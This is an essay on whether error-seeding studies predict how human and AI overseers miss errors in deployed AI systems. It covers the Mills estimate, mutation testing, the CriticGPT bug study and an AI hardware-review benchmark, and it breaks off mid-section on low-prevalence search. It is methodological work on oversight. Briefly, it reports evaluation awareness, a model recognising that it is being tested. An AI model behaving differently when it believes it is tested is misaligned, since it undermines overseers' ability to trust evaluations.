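# Do errors planted in laboratory studies predict how AI systems fail in deployment?

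## What seeded-error studies are and what ecological validity means

In a seeded-error study, researchers plant known errors in a piece of work and count how many a reviewer finds. Software engineers have long used the method on programs. Researchers now apply it to AI systems by planting mistakes in a model's answers, in its code, or partway through the run of an agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps), then seeing whether a person, another model or the system itself detects them. These studies interest people who deploy AI systems and want to know how many mistakes will get past the people or programs checking the work.

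In a simple seeded-error study, researchers collect 100 AI-written answers and confirm that all are correct. They edit 50 so that each contains one error, leave the other 50 unchanged, shuffle them together and ask reviewers to mark the answers with errors. Suppose the reviewers mark 35 of the 50 edited answers and 5 of the 50 correct ones. Their detection rate, the share of errors they catch, is 70%, and their miss rate is 30%. The five correct answers they marked are false alarms. Half of the 100 answers contain an error, so the prevalence is 50%.

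The planted mistakes are called seeded errors. A natural error is one that an AI system or a person made without anyone planting it, and the overseer is the person or model whose job is to catch mistakes. A failure is an error that nobody catches and that affects a user or the world. Whether the same overseer would also miss 30% of the errors in the system's everyday output, letting some become failures, depends on how closely those 100 answers, and the conditions under which people read them, resemble the job.

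### Three uses of seeding

Like the 100-answer design, most seeding in AI research tests an overseer. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then compared human reviewers and AI critics on how many of the bugs they caught. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers to compare AI systems that review manuscripts. A planted error can be tiny. One edit in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) changes a 2.25× speed-up to 2.5× near the start of a paper whose results still give the original figure.

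Engineers also seed errors to learn how a system copes when part of it fails. This method, called fault injection, needs no reviewer. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) ran 122 trials on OpenStack, a platform for running cloud services, each with one deliberately broken function. They ran the same workload on every version and recorded the outcome. Sometimes a service crashed, and sometimes the platform returned an error message. In the worst cases, the platform reported success but left behind a storage volume or virtual machine that did not work. Such an error, which produces no warning, crash or failed test, is called a silent error. De Rosa and colleagues distinguish fault injection from mutation testing, in which programmers alter code to see whether their tests detect the change. An alteration can be useful for grading tests without resembling any fault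 that a developer would leave in a finished product.

Finally, seeding can help a team estimate how many errors remain in a piece of work. The team plants a known number of errors and uses the share that reviewers find to estimate the share of natural errors they have found. Software engineers call this calculation the Mills estimate. It depends more than the other uses do on seeded errors resembling natural ones. If the planted errors are somewhat too hard to find, the estimate of remaining errors will be too high, but a comparison of two overseers can still be valid because both face the same errors.

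### Why plant errors at all

Researchers could instead watch overseers do their real work, but nobody knows where the errors in that work are. When a reviewer approves an answer, either the answer is right or the reviewer has missed something, and finding out which takes a better reviewer. McAleese and colleagues give this as a main reason for planting bugs. Their contractors could struggle to check obscure claims in a critique or to notice an important problem it had left out. The contractors also agreed with one another less when they judged critiques of unaltered code. A planted bug, by contrast, comes with a description written by the person who inserted it.

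Seeding also gives researchers control over the errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* seeded errors at several levels of severity, from subtle to blatant, and found that detection rose with severity for almost every system. With natural errors, severity would be hard to separate from the type of error, the field and the author's skill.

The third reason is that the relevant cases are rare. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish breast-screening trial in which standard reading found cancer in 5 of every 1,000 women. At that rate, a researcher who wanted 50 such cases from ordinary screening would need about 10,000 women. Cases in which an AI system misjudges a cancer are rarer still. Another experiment in the review avoided this problem by planting errors. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and the suggestion was wrong on 12 of the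 last 40. The radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestion was wrong. The high error rate made it possible to study AI mistakes with few mammograms, but it also made the experiment unlike practice, because a hospital would be very unlikely to keep software that was wrong 30% of the time.

### Brunswik, Hammond and a term that changed its meaning

Ecological validity is how closely a study's conditions match the setting researchers want to learn about, so that the result holds there. A study's ecological validity therefore depends on the setting in question. The 100-answer test might be a good match for a contractor who grades chatbot answers all day but a poor one for a nurse who glances at a single answer between patients.

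"Ecological validity" originally had another meaning. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who moved from Vienna to Berkeley in the 1930s, used it for the correlation between a cue and what the cue indicates. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* illustrates this with an observer who guesses a stranger's age from cues such as wrinkles or grey hair. The correlation between a cue and the true age is the cue's ecological validity. The correlation between the cue and the observer's guess is "cue utilization", and the match between guesses and true ages is "achievement". People can rely heavily on an uninformative cue or ignore a good one. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) stress in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* that Brunswik's ecological validity is a correlation coefficient that describes an environment, not the quality of an experiment.

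The old meaning is still useful for thinking about overseers, who also work from cues such as an odd number, a missing source, or two passages that disagree. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* created some types of error by changing a figure or reversing a statement while leaving the corroborating passages intact, so a contradiction was an excellent sign of a planted error. A contradiction is probably a weaker sign of a natural error, because an author who miscalculates a figure will often copy the wrong figure everywhere. A reviewer who was good at spotting contradictions and little else would therefore perform better in such a study than in actual use.

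Brunswik had a separate idea, representative design, to address whether results generalise. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about a population of people sample people from it. By the same logic, those who want to draw conclusions about a range of situations should sample situations from it. Brunswik criticised what *Keep it real* describes as "systematic design", in which experimenters hand-pick a few variables and manipulate them, often in combinations that do not occur in nature.

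Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist at the University of Colorado, spent decades defending this idea. His *Representative Design* (1998) explains Brunswik's charge that psychologists applied a "double standard" in studies of how well people judge one another's character. Experimenters would recruit up to several hundred judges, have them all assess the same person, and then report how accurately people in general judge people in general, even though they had sampled only one person to be judged.

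Researchers can easily make the same mistake with seeded errors. If two hundred reviewers all look for the same five planted errors, the study has a sample of two hundred reviewers but only five errors. Some recent work accounts for this. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* groups its results by error, in 145 clusters, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* calculates its margins of uncertainty by resampling whole papers. Such margins show how much the result might change with another batch of errors from the same procedure. They do not account for differences between errors produced by that procedure and errors that arise naturally.

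Experimental psychologists had two replies to Brunswik. The first was that nobody can sample situations. Hammond thought recording was solving this problem, since a researcher could now replay a weather forecaster's radar tapes. Deployment logs, which record what an AI system in real use was asked, did and returned, could serve the same purpose. The second reply was that the psychologists didn't want to generalise, only to test a hypothesis under conditions they chose. Hammond called this an impasse and asked authors and editors to make their position clear. The second reply is reasonable for a study of a mechanism but weak for one whose abstract makes claims about deployment.

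Hammond (1978) warned that psychologists were confusing representative design with ecological validity and reducing both to clichés. By 1998, Hammond complained, it was common to call an experiment ecologically valid because its conditions somehow resembled the "real world". Brunswik had used the term for the correlation between a cue and what it indicates, but psychologists were now using it to mean representative design. Hammond found it ironic that psychologists who disparaged representative design were demanding it under the wrong name.

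The confusion persists in AI research. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) defines ecological validity as the extent to which a benchmark's tasks resemble real workflows, and cites Brunswik's 1956 book in support. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), on tests of the most advanced models, uses the term to mean that the measurement setting approximates deployment. This modern sense is too well established to reverse, and the definition above follows it. Hammond's demand that researchers name the conditions they have in mind still applies. Holleman and colleagues would prefer that researchers stop calling for more ecological validity and instead specify the context that interests them.

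### What it is not, and two hard cases

External validity is the broader concept of whether a result holds for other people, tasks, places and times. A finding can repeat across a dozen laboratories and still fail in a particular hospital if that hospital differs from all of them in a relevant way.

Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* gives an example of failure, in which models earned top scores on questions about chest X-rays without receiving the images. A seeded-error study is meant to measure skill at catching errors, but it may instead measure skill at spotting edits. Such problems are common in AI testing. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which had a contested definition of what they measured or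 no definition at all. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) identifies another property, predictive criterion validity, which is whether the score predicts performance in deployment. Establishing this requires data from deployment, because even close inspection of the test is not enough.

People often mistake surface realism, the quality of looking like the real thing, for ecological validity. Realism was already in dispute in the 1890s, when a critic objected that the boxes in which Edward Thorndike studied how cats learn were unnatural. Thorndike replied that the critic had named nothing concrete that was wrong with the boxes, and Holleman and colleagues quote his reply with approval.

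The bug study by McAleese and colleagues used a realistic task with unrepresentative errors. The programming requests were real, ChatGPT had written the Python code, and the reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI paid for such work. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each review. However, contractors wrote the bugs and were told to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. These bugs were more severe on average than the natural ones in a comparison set, and harder for people to spot. Judges preferred the AI's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on the inserted bugs, but 63% of the time on natural ones. The natural set was also biased, because it consisted of bugs that a human rater had already noticed.

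Driving in a simulator, by contrast, is an artificial task that predicts real driving well, even though a crash poses no danger. In *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*, researchers gave people dronabinol, a form of THC, the main psychoactive ingredient of cannabis, and measured how much they weaved within their lane. With a placebo, the measure was 19.6 centimetres on the road and 20.3 in the simulator. With 20 milligrams of the drug, it was 22.1 and 23.3, an increase of about 2.5 centimetres on the road and 3 in the simulator. The researchers found no significant difference between the two environments, but with only about twenty drivers they could have missed a modest one. The simulator matched the road less well when people had to follow another car. Without the drug, drivers took 2.75 seconds to respond to the lead car's changes of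 speed on the road and 2.29 in the simulator, and they were quicker in the simulator at every dose.

So the same apparatus predicted one behaviour well and another less well. Ecological validity applies to a particular result, and it depends on whether the study matches the real-world conditions that affect that result. The absence of wind and fear of death in a simulator may matter a great deal for one measure and hardly at all for another.

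### The argument from laboratory to deployment

Applying a result from one setting to another, with the assumptions stated, is usually called transport. For a seeded-error study, this requires four assumptions. The reasoning starts from an observation, for example that an overseer missed 30% of the seeded errors.

1. The seeded errors match the natural ones in kind and difficulty: the same types, in similar proportions, equally hard to find.
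2. Errors turn up as often in the study as they do at work, and at similar points in the task.
3. The overseer has the same tools, information, time and workload in both settings.
4. Catching or missing an error has the same consequences in both, and nobody behaves differently because it is a test.

Therefore the overseer will miss about 30% of natural errors in deployment.

There is evidence that results change when these premises fail. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) had a language model look for errors planted in documents. It found 75% of absurd insertions but only 50% of reversed meanings and of typographical corruptions, so the average depends on which errors the researchers chose to plant. Results also depend on the source of the errors. De Rosa and colleagues compared 37 functions in which they could plant faults by three methods: a fixed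 catalogue of faults and each of two language models. The methods produced similar numbers of visible failures (19, 18 and 22) but different kinds. Among the 20 of these functions that belonged to one OpenStack service, the catalogue's faults caused one outright crash and seven silent failures, while one language model's faults caused six crashes and two silent failures. Researchers who claim representativeness, the closeness of seeded errors to natural ones, therefore have to state in which respect. De Rosa and colleagues list the change to the code, its location, what triggers it, its context and the way it fails.

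On frequency, the radiologists met a wrong suggestion in almost every third case, and a radiologist who sees the software fail ten times in a morning has more reason to check it carefully than one who sees it fail once a month. On setting, the model that Parekh and colleagues tested recovered 50% of planted errors from single documents, 60% from small batches and 2.8% from large batches, where it also invented errors that no document contained. The sample was too small to confirm the difference between single documents and small batches. On the last premise, *The Evaluation Differential* collects signs of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. One sign comes from the system card (the developer's published report on a model) for Claude Opus 4.7, which reports that the model said it was in a test at a rate of 9%.

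Researchers can check the first three premises largely against records of ordinary use. Consequences are harder to check, because a record of a conversation seldom includes what happened to the user afterwards. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) similarly distinguishes assumptions that require conversation data from those that require data on real outcomes.

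If all the premises are true, the conclusion follows, apart from sampling error, but it can still hold when one of them is false. A mismatch between the study and deployment doesn't affect the prediction if the overseer behaves the same way in both, as with the weaving drivers. Two mismatches can also cancel out. For example, a study might raise the miss rate by using bugs that are too hard and lower it by planting errors so often that reviewers stay alert. A prediction that is right for this reason is right by luck, so it gives no reason to trust the next one.

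A miss rate is also not yet a count of failures. The expected number is

failures = items reviewed × prevalence × miss rate × share of missed errors that affect someone.

If a system produces 10,000 answers, 2% of them contain an error, the overseer misses 30% of those errors, and half of the missed errors affect somebody, the result is 30 failures. The seeded-error study supplies only the 30% miss rate, so the other figures have to come from other sources.

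### Four strengths of conclusion

Most conclusions don't require the full argument. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), whose main example is automated driving, recommends establishing which claim a measurement supports, and under which conditions and assumptions, before considering the score. Claims from seeded-error studies fall into four levels of strength.

The weakest claim is that an effect exists. The mammogram experiment showed that a wrong suggestion from an AI can mislead a trained radiologist. Sánchez classes such simulated reading experiments as a "signal", good for generating hypotheses, which seems about right. To believe that the effect also occurs in clinics, we need to assume only that nothing there prevents it.

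A claim that subtle errors escape more often than blatant ones, or that a drug makes driving worse, is stronger because it gives a direction. Driving-simulator researchers call success at this level relative validity. *Beyond Basics* explains the term with drunk and sober drivers, each tested in a simulator and on the road. If the numbers agree, the simulator has absolute validity. If they differ but alcohol has a similar effect in both places, it has relative validity. According to *Correspondence between Simulator and On-Road Drive Performance*, simulators have limited absolute validity but can still be useful for assessing at-risk drivers before anyone faces the dangers of a road test. The direction was also the same in both settings of the bug study, where judges preferred the AI's critiques on inserted and natural bugs, though by a smaller margin on the natural ones.

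The ranking of two overseers can reverse when the mix of error types changes. Suppose overseer A misses 10% of numerical slips and 60% of reversed conclusions, and overseer B misses 30% of each. On a seeded set with equal numbers of both, A misses 35% and B misses 30%, so B ranks higher. If nine in ten natural errors are numerical slips, A misses 15% in deployment and B still misses 30%, so A ranks higher. A ranking is safe from this problem only when one overseer is better on every type of error, or when the gap is very large. On the astrophysics papers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, one AI reviewer found 40.7% of the planted errors, and two built on openly available models found at most 2.3%. Only a very unusual mix of natural errors would reverse that order. A system called Skepthical led the strongest single language model by about nine points, and an ordinary change in the mix might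 erase that lead.

The strongest claim a seeded-error study can make is a rate, such as that an overseer will miss 30% of errors in deployment. This requires all four premises, or evidence that any that fail make no difference. Without that support, a study can sometimes still set a limit on how many errors an overseer will catch. The weakest reviewers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* found fewer than 5% of the planted errors even when these were blatant. These reviewers would catch very little in practice as long as natural errors are, on the whole, no easier to find than blatant planted ones, even if the two kinds are not equally hard.

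## Whether seeded errors are as hard to find as natural ones

The first premise of the argument is that seeded errors match natural ones in kind and difficulty. An overseer will look better in the study than at work if the seeds are too easy, and worse if they are too hard. For example, a mismatch can badly skew the Mills estimate of how many errors remain in a program.

### The Mills estimate

Harlan Mills, who worked at IBM, proposed the method in 1972. A team plants S errors in a program, and testers find s of them, which is a share of s/S. The testers also find n natural errors out of an unknown total N, a share of n/N. If the two kinds of error are equally easy to find, the shares should be about the same:

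s / S = n / N, and therefore N = n × S / s.

An exercise in Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a page of course notes, has a team plant 100 faults. Testers find 73 of these and 219 natural ones. The estimated natural total is 219 × 100 / 73 = 300, so 81 natural faults remain. (The 27 seeds that nobody found are also still in the program, and the team had better take them out.)

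Suppose natural faults are harder to spot, and testers find them at half the rate of the seeds, 36.5% instead of 73%. The true total is then 219 / 0.365 = 600, and 381 faults remain. The team's two counts are still 73 and 219, so it can't tell from them whether 81 or 381 faults remain. The estimate can also be too high. If testers find natural faults at 1.25 times the rate of the seeds, the true total is 240 and only 21 remain.

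In general, if r is the detection rate for natural errors divided by the rate for seeds, the true total is

N = n × S / (s × r).

The Mills estimate assumes that r is 1, meaning that natural faults are as easy to find as seeded ones. Halving r doubles the estimated total, but it multiplies the number of remaining faults by almost five, from 81 to 381. This multiplier grows as testers find a larger share of the seeds, so a high detection rate on seeds can be falsely reassuring. If testers find 95 of the 100 seeds and 285 natural faults, the estimated total is again 300, with 15 remaining. If r is really one half, 315 remain, which is 21 times as many.

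Planting more seeds reduces only the uncertainty due to chance. With 100 seeds, that uncertainty is about nine percentage points either way in the detection rate, which puts the natural total between roughly 270 and 340. A thousand seeds would narrow that range, but around the wrong number if r is not 1. To find r, somebody has to measure how often testers find natural errors, which requires a set of natural errors whose locations are already known.

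### Early tests on programs that people wrote

Knight and Ammann (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, checked the assumptions behind the estimate. They took 17 Pascal programs, written independently to do the same job, and made 408 versions of them, each with one planted error. They measured how hard an error was to find by mean time to failure, the average time a program runs before the error causes it to fail. This measures how hard errors are to find by testing, and a person reading the code might find different errors hard.

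A later summary, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, evaluates three assumptions. The experiment supported the assumption that seeded and natural errors are about equally hard to find, because both kinds could be arbitrarily difficult. It did not support the assumption that all errors of one type are equally hard to find. The assumption that errors don't affect one another was false, because a seeded error occasionally corrected a natural one. This could happen if a loop stopped one step too early and the seeded error made it run one step longer.

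The support for the first assumption is weaker than it sounds. Even if both kinds of error range from easy to very hard to find, their average detection rates may differ, and the Mills estimate needs those averages to match. The result on types is probably more important for AI work. A researcher who plants numerical slips because a system makes them has matched the type, but the planted slips may still be much easier or harder to find than the system's own.

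Twenty years later, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared real faults with two kinds of seeded faults, those planted by hand and mutants. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small change made automatically, such as a different constant, a swapped operator, a reversed condition or a deleted statement.

Andrews and colleagues took their real faults from a single program, Space, which the European Space Agency had developed. Space had 5,905 lines of code and 38 known faults that people had corrected during testing and use. The hand-planted faults were in the Siemens suite, seven much smaller programs that researchers had used for years. Ten people had planted these faults, trying to make them as realistic as possible. Andrews and colleagues generated mutants of all eight programs, drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests for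 each program, and recorded the share of faults and the share of mutants that each set detected.

On Space, the average test set detected 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults. On every Siemens program, it detected more of the mutants than of the hand-planted faults, by 6 to 34 percentage points. Either the mutants in those programs were unusually easy to detect or the planted faults were unusually hard. To decide between these explanations, Andrews and colleagues looked at individual tests. On average, 14% of the available tests detected a given real fault in Space, and 3.5% detected a given hand-planted fault in the Siemens programs. Better tests for Space don't explain the difference, because those tests detected mutants less often than the Siemens tests did.

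The Siemens faults looked hard to detect partly because of how their creators chose them. The creators discarded every fault that 350 or more tests detected, about 38% of the candidates, and another 18% that were too hard to detect. Removing the easiest third or so makes the remaining faults look hard as a set, however realistic each one is.

Andrews and colleagues concluded that carefully chosen mutants can stand in for real faults and that hand-planted faults make tests look worse than they are. The evidence for the first conclusion is thin because only one program, Space, had real faults, and it was more than ten times as long as any of the others. This makes the effect of real faults hard to separate from the effect of program size. The second conclusion has a clear mechanism behind it, but most of the Siemens programs had too few faults for their individual differences from Space to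 be statistically significant.

### The dispute over mutants

Mutants are attractive because a computer can make thousands of them by a rule that anyone can repeat, but they look too simple to represent real mistakes. The same Simon Fraser University course notes give the standard defence, which has two parts. The first is that good programmers write nearly correct code, so a single small change is a fair model of a realistic bug. The second is that complex errors are "coupled" to simple ones, meaning that tests good enough to catch the simple errors will also catch the complex ones.

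Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared seeded errors, called mutants, with 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs totalling 321,000 lines of code. Developers had fixed each fault and had a test that exposed it. For each fault, the researchers ran the developers' tests with and without that test to see whether adding it also caught any mutants that the other tests had missed. If it did, they counted the fault as coupled to a mutant.

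They found this for 73% of the faults. They then read through the other 95. For 32 of these, a stronger or additional rule for making mutants would have helped. For the remaining 63, about 17% of all the faults, they couldn't think of a suitable rule. In 37 of those 63, the developer had used the wrong algorithm, a mistake unlike any made by swapping a single operator, and the repair was to modify or rewrite the algorithm.

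Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 sets of tests automatically and found that those that caught more mutants tended to catch more real faults, with a correlation that was usually moderate or strong. Because a set of tests that runs more of the program will catch more of both, they repeated the comparison using only mutants in code that both sets of tests ran. The relationship still held, but coverage mattered too. A developer's new test caught 28 additional mutants on average when it ran code that no earlier test had reached, compared with two when it reached no new code.

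The number of tests can mislead in a similar way, because a larger set has more chances to catch both mutants and real faults. Andrews and colleagues therefore gave every set in a comparison the same number of tests. In the correlations that Just and colleagues report, one tool produced an average of 68 tests per set and another nearly 48,000. Their paper also describes an attempt by Namin and Kakarla to repeat the work on Space, the program that had supplied the best evidence for mutants, with a different tool for making them. Namin and Kakarla found only a weak correlation between catching mutants and catching real faults.

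Engineers at Google later repeated the coupling test on a larger scale. For *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues gathered 1,502 bugs that developers had marked as high priority and recently fixed. They generated almost 400,000 mutants in the code that the fixes had changed. For 1,043 of the bugs (70%), the existing tests missed at least one mutant that the test accompanying the fix caught. If the developers had seen that mutant when they wrote the faulty code, they might have written the missing test and found the bug.

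Petrović and colleagues examined 50 of the 459 uncoupled bugs and judged that no obvious rule could have produced a matching mutant for 23 of them. If those 50 are typical, about 14% of all the bugs were of this kind, close to the 17% in the Java programs. They concluded that mutants help to check whether a programmer has implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether it was the right algorithm.

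So there is good evidence that a team which writes tests to catch mutants will also catch many real bugs. This doesn't make mutants suitable for the Mills estimate or for predicting a miss rate. Coupling concerns whether a test that catches a mutant will also catch a real bug, not whether a typical set of tests finds mutants and real bugs equally often, which is the r in the formula.

Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*, measured something closer to r. They studied eight methods for ordering tests so that faults are found early, using the same 357 Java faults. On average, the methods looked about 20% better on mutants than on real faults. The researchers then removed mutants that were trivial to catch and redundant mutants, which were certain to be caught if another mutant was. After that, the methods looked about 3% worse on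 mutants. Both comparisons used the same programs and the same rules for making mutants, so the selection of mutants alone changed the direction of the bias.

Luo and colleagues also found that, depending on the program, the method that does best on mutants may not do best on real faults. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that mutants can predict how methods rank on real faults, even if they can't predict the rates.

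### Bugs in code that AI systems wrote

People made all of these faults, and automatic tests did most of the reviewing. An AI overseer reading AI-written code is a different case, because a language model may make mistakes that look plausible to other language models.

The 2024 bug study by McAleese and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, since its critic models belonged to the GPT-4 family, but it still shows how hard it is to compare inserted and natural bugs fairly. The inserted bugs looked harder to find than the natural ones. However, the natural set included only bugs that someone had noticed, and the unnoticed ones were presumably harder to find.

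There were signs of such bugs elsewhere in the study. The researchers ran a version of CriticGPT, the critic OpenAI trained for the project, on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code. When the critic flagged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of those cases they agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers again without a critique, the new rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, but they suggest that people had missed many natural errors.

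In a smaller experiment, McAleese and colleagues sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard competition problems and paired ones that passed the tests with ones that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution in each pair, without running the code. Critiques from an early critic did not help them significantly, and the researchers reported that the critics couldn't spot the bugs. These errors were natural too, and they seem to have been harder for the critic to find than the inserted ones, although the problems were also harder.

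When CriticGPT was trained on inserted bugs by reinforcement learning alone, its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. An overseer trained on seeded errors can therefore score well on new seeds from the same source while reporting fewer of the errors that its trainers seldom planted.

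*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), a much newer study, avoids the problem of using only natural bugs that a person has noticed. It tested 12 language models as reviewers of register-transfer level code, which describes how a digital circuit moves data on each tick of its clock. Each model received a specification and one module written in Verilog, and had to decide whether the module was correct without running a simulation.

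The main set has 114 designs, each with one correct and one buggy module. Engineers planted 17 of the bugs. The other 97 were real failures by models in the Qwen2.5-Coder family that had been asked to write correct code. Simulation exposed these failures, so no person needed to notice them first. This is a useful alternative to planting errors. Researchers give a model an ordinary task, run its work through an automatic check, and keep what fails. The errors are natural, but researchers know which modules contain them. The method will still miss the hardest silent errors, because it only collects errors the check can detect.

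For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had both a natural bug of this kind and a mutant of the same correct module. Each of the 12 models reviewed both versions of all 42 designs, giving 504 judgements on natural bugs and 504 on mutants.

| Result on the 42 matched designs | Natural bugs | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs missed | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Correct modules rejected | 22.0% | 20.6% |

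The models missed three times as many natural bugs as mutants. False alarms hardly changed, which makes sense because the correct modules were the same in both conditions. Mahmud suggests that a mutant changes one visible symbol, while a bug written by a language model is in code the model generated to look right.

One weak reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, accounts for 9 of the 28 missed natural bugs and 4 of the 9 missed mutants. Without it, the counts are 19 and 5 out of 462, so the gap does not depend on that model. Ten of the twelve models missed more natural bugs than mutants. One missed equal numbers of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one mutant and no natural bugs.

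The effective sample is still smaller than 504, because twelve models read the same 42 natural bugs, and if one model misses a bug, several others may well miss it too. Mahmud's significance test treats the judgements as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. This is a milder form of Hammond's double standard, with many judges and few things to judge. The direction seems believable, but I would not rely on the factor of three for another set of designs.

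Difficulty also varied by kind of mutant. On the full set of 50 mutated designs, the models missed 6 of 120 mutants (5%) that swapped the two outcomes of a conditional expression, but none of the 132 that swapped logical operators. The miss rate for the first kind was close to the one for natural bugs, so a study that planted only the second kind would have underestimated how often the models miss natural bugs.

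Some reviewers also caught bugs mainly because they rejected most of what they saw. On the main set, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the bugs but rejected 58.8% of the correct modules. When Mahmud had it write its reasoning before its verdict, its false alarm rate fell to 19.3% and its miss rate rose to 8.8%. A reviewer that rejects most modules will catch easy and hard bugs alike, so its miss rate can hide a real difference in difficulty.

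Some apparent natural bugs may not be bugs, and counting them can make natural bugs look much harder to find than they are. Mahmud began with 120 designs and found six in which the supposedly buggy module was functionally equivalent to the correct one and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six produced 59 of the 118 apparent misses on the full set, so the reviewer was right in half of them. Before Mahmud removed the six designs, most models seemed to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one version of the code generator. Afterwards, nine of the twelve models missed none.

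A modest difference in detection rates can cause a large error in the Mills estimate of remaining bugs. Suppose a chip project contains 1,000 natural bugs and reviewers find 944 of them, matching the 5.6% miss rate. If the team calibrates with mutants, of which the same reviewers find 98.2%, it will estimate a total of about 961 bugs and conclude that 17 remain, when 56 actually do. The estimated total is only 4% too low, but the estimate of remaining bugs is less than a third of the true number.

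### Why the bias runs in both directions

Seeded errors were harder to find than natural ones in the Siemens programs and in the CriticGPT study, but easier to find in the hardware study. The researchers selected their errors differently, so these results don't contradict one another.

People who plant errors by hand usually want a challenging test, so they discard errors that are easy to find. To identify these, the Siemens researchers counted how many tests caught each fault, and OpenAI's contractors checked their bugs against an AI critic. Programs that generate mutants don't select for difficulty. Many of their changes are obvious to anyone who reads the line, and these stay in the set unless somebody filters them out, as Luo and colleagues did.

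Selection affects natural errors as well. Imagine 100 natural errors, of which 50 are easy and 50 are hard. A reviewer finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, which makes 45 + 15 = 60 in all. Now give a second, equally skilled reviewer one of three sets:

- All 100 errors. The second reviewer also finds 60%.
- The 60 errors that the first reviewer found. Most of these are easy, and the second reviewer finds 75%.
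- The 40 errors that the first reviewer missed. Only 5 of these are easy, and the second reviewer finds 37.5%.

Seeded errors with a 60% detection rate would match the whole population of natural errors, but they would look too hard beside the errors somebody had already found and too easy beside the ones somebody had missed. Collections of real faults from bug trackers resemble the already-found errors, since a developer had to find each fault before fixing it. The natural bugs in the CriticGPT study do too. The study's finding that inserted bugs were harder to detect therefore holds for a comparison with bugs people had noticed, but it doesn't establish that inserted bugs were harder to detect than ChatGPT's bugs in general.

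Which natural errors to compare seeded errors with depends on the overseer's job. An overseer who reads everything a system produces faces all of its errors, while one who reads only output that has passed another check faces the errors that check missed, and should expect to miss a larger share of them.

How hard an error is to find also depends on the reviewer. OpenAI's contractors selected many of their bugs because ChatGPT sometimes missed them, which put ChatGPT at a disadvantage against any reviewer with different weaknesses. ChatGPT still caught more of the inserted bugs than the human contractors did, and the selection makes that result more convincing.

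Seeded errors can be easier to find than natural ones when an overseer's designer also chooses the seeds. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes an air traffic control simulator in which each test had been tried on a bug picked by the person who wrote the test. Canedo points out that such a bug reflects that person's blind spots. One test checked the width of the loop that an aircraft flies while it waits to land. A mutation shrank the loop by 24%, and the test allowed only 6%, but it still passed because it used the same faulty code to calculate the expected width.

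An AI reviewer could miss a model's error if it shares the misconception behind it. Errors planted by an outside source would rarely expose this weakness, because that source doesn't share the misconception. The same concern applies when researchers insert errors into a model's reasoning and have the same model check it.

A biased result can still be useful if we know how the researchers chose their seeded errors. If they generated simple mutants and kept the obvious ones, the miss rate is better read as a minimum than as a forecast. If they kept only errors that had fooled a capable reviewer, the miss rate may serve as a maximum, but only for the kinds of error they planted. Errors of other kinds, such as a wrong algorithm or a misunderstood request, could have a much higher miss rate, and only a comparison with deployment logs can show how common they are.

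## How often errors occur, and when

The second premise of the argument is that errors occur as often in the study as they do at work, and at similar points in the task. Even if planted errors match natural ones exactly in kind and difficulty, a study can measure the wrong miss rate, because people search differently when errors are common. Half of the answers in the 100-answer example contain an error, as do half of the modules in Mahmud's hardware study. An AI system that a company has chosen to deploy may be wrong once in 50 answers, or once in 500.

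### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists who study visual search ask people to look for a target in pictures, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, and vary how many of the pictures contain one. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, reports that people in a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Researchers call this rise in misses as targets become rarer the low-prevalence effect. According to Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, it also occurs among newly trained airport screeners and specialists who read cervical screening tests.

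People seem to miss rare targets partly because they stop searching sooner. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people made fewer eye movements when targets were rare and more often failed to look at the target.

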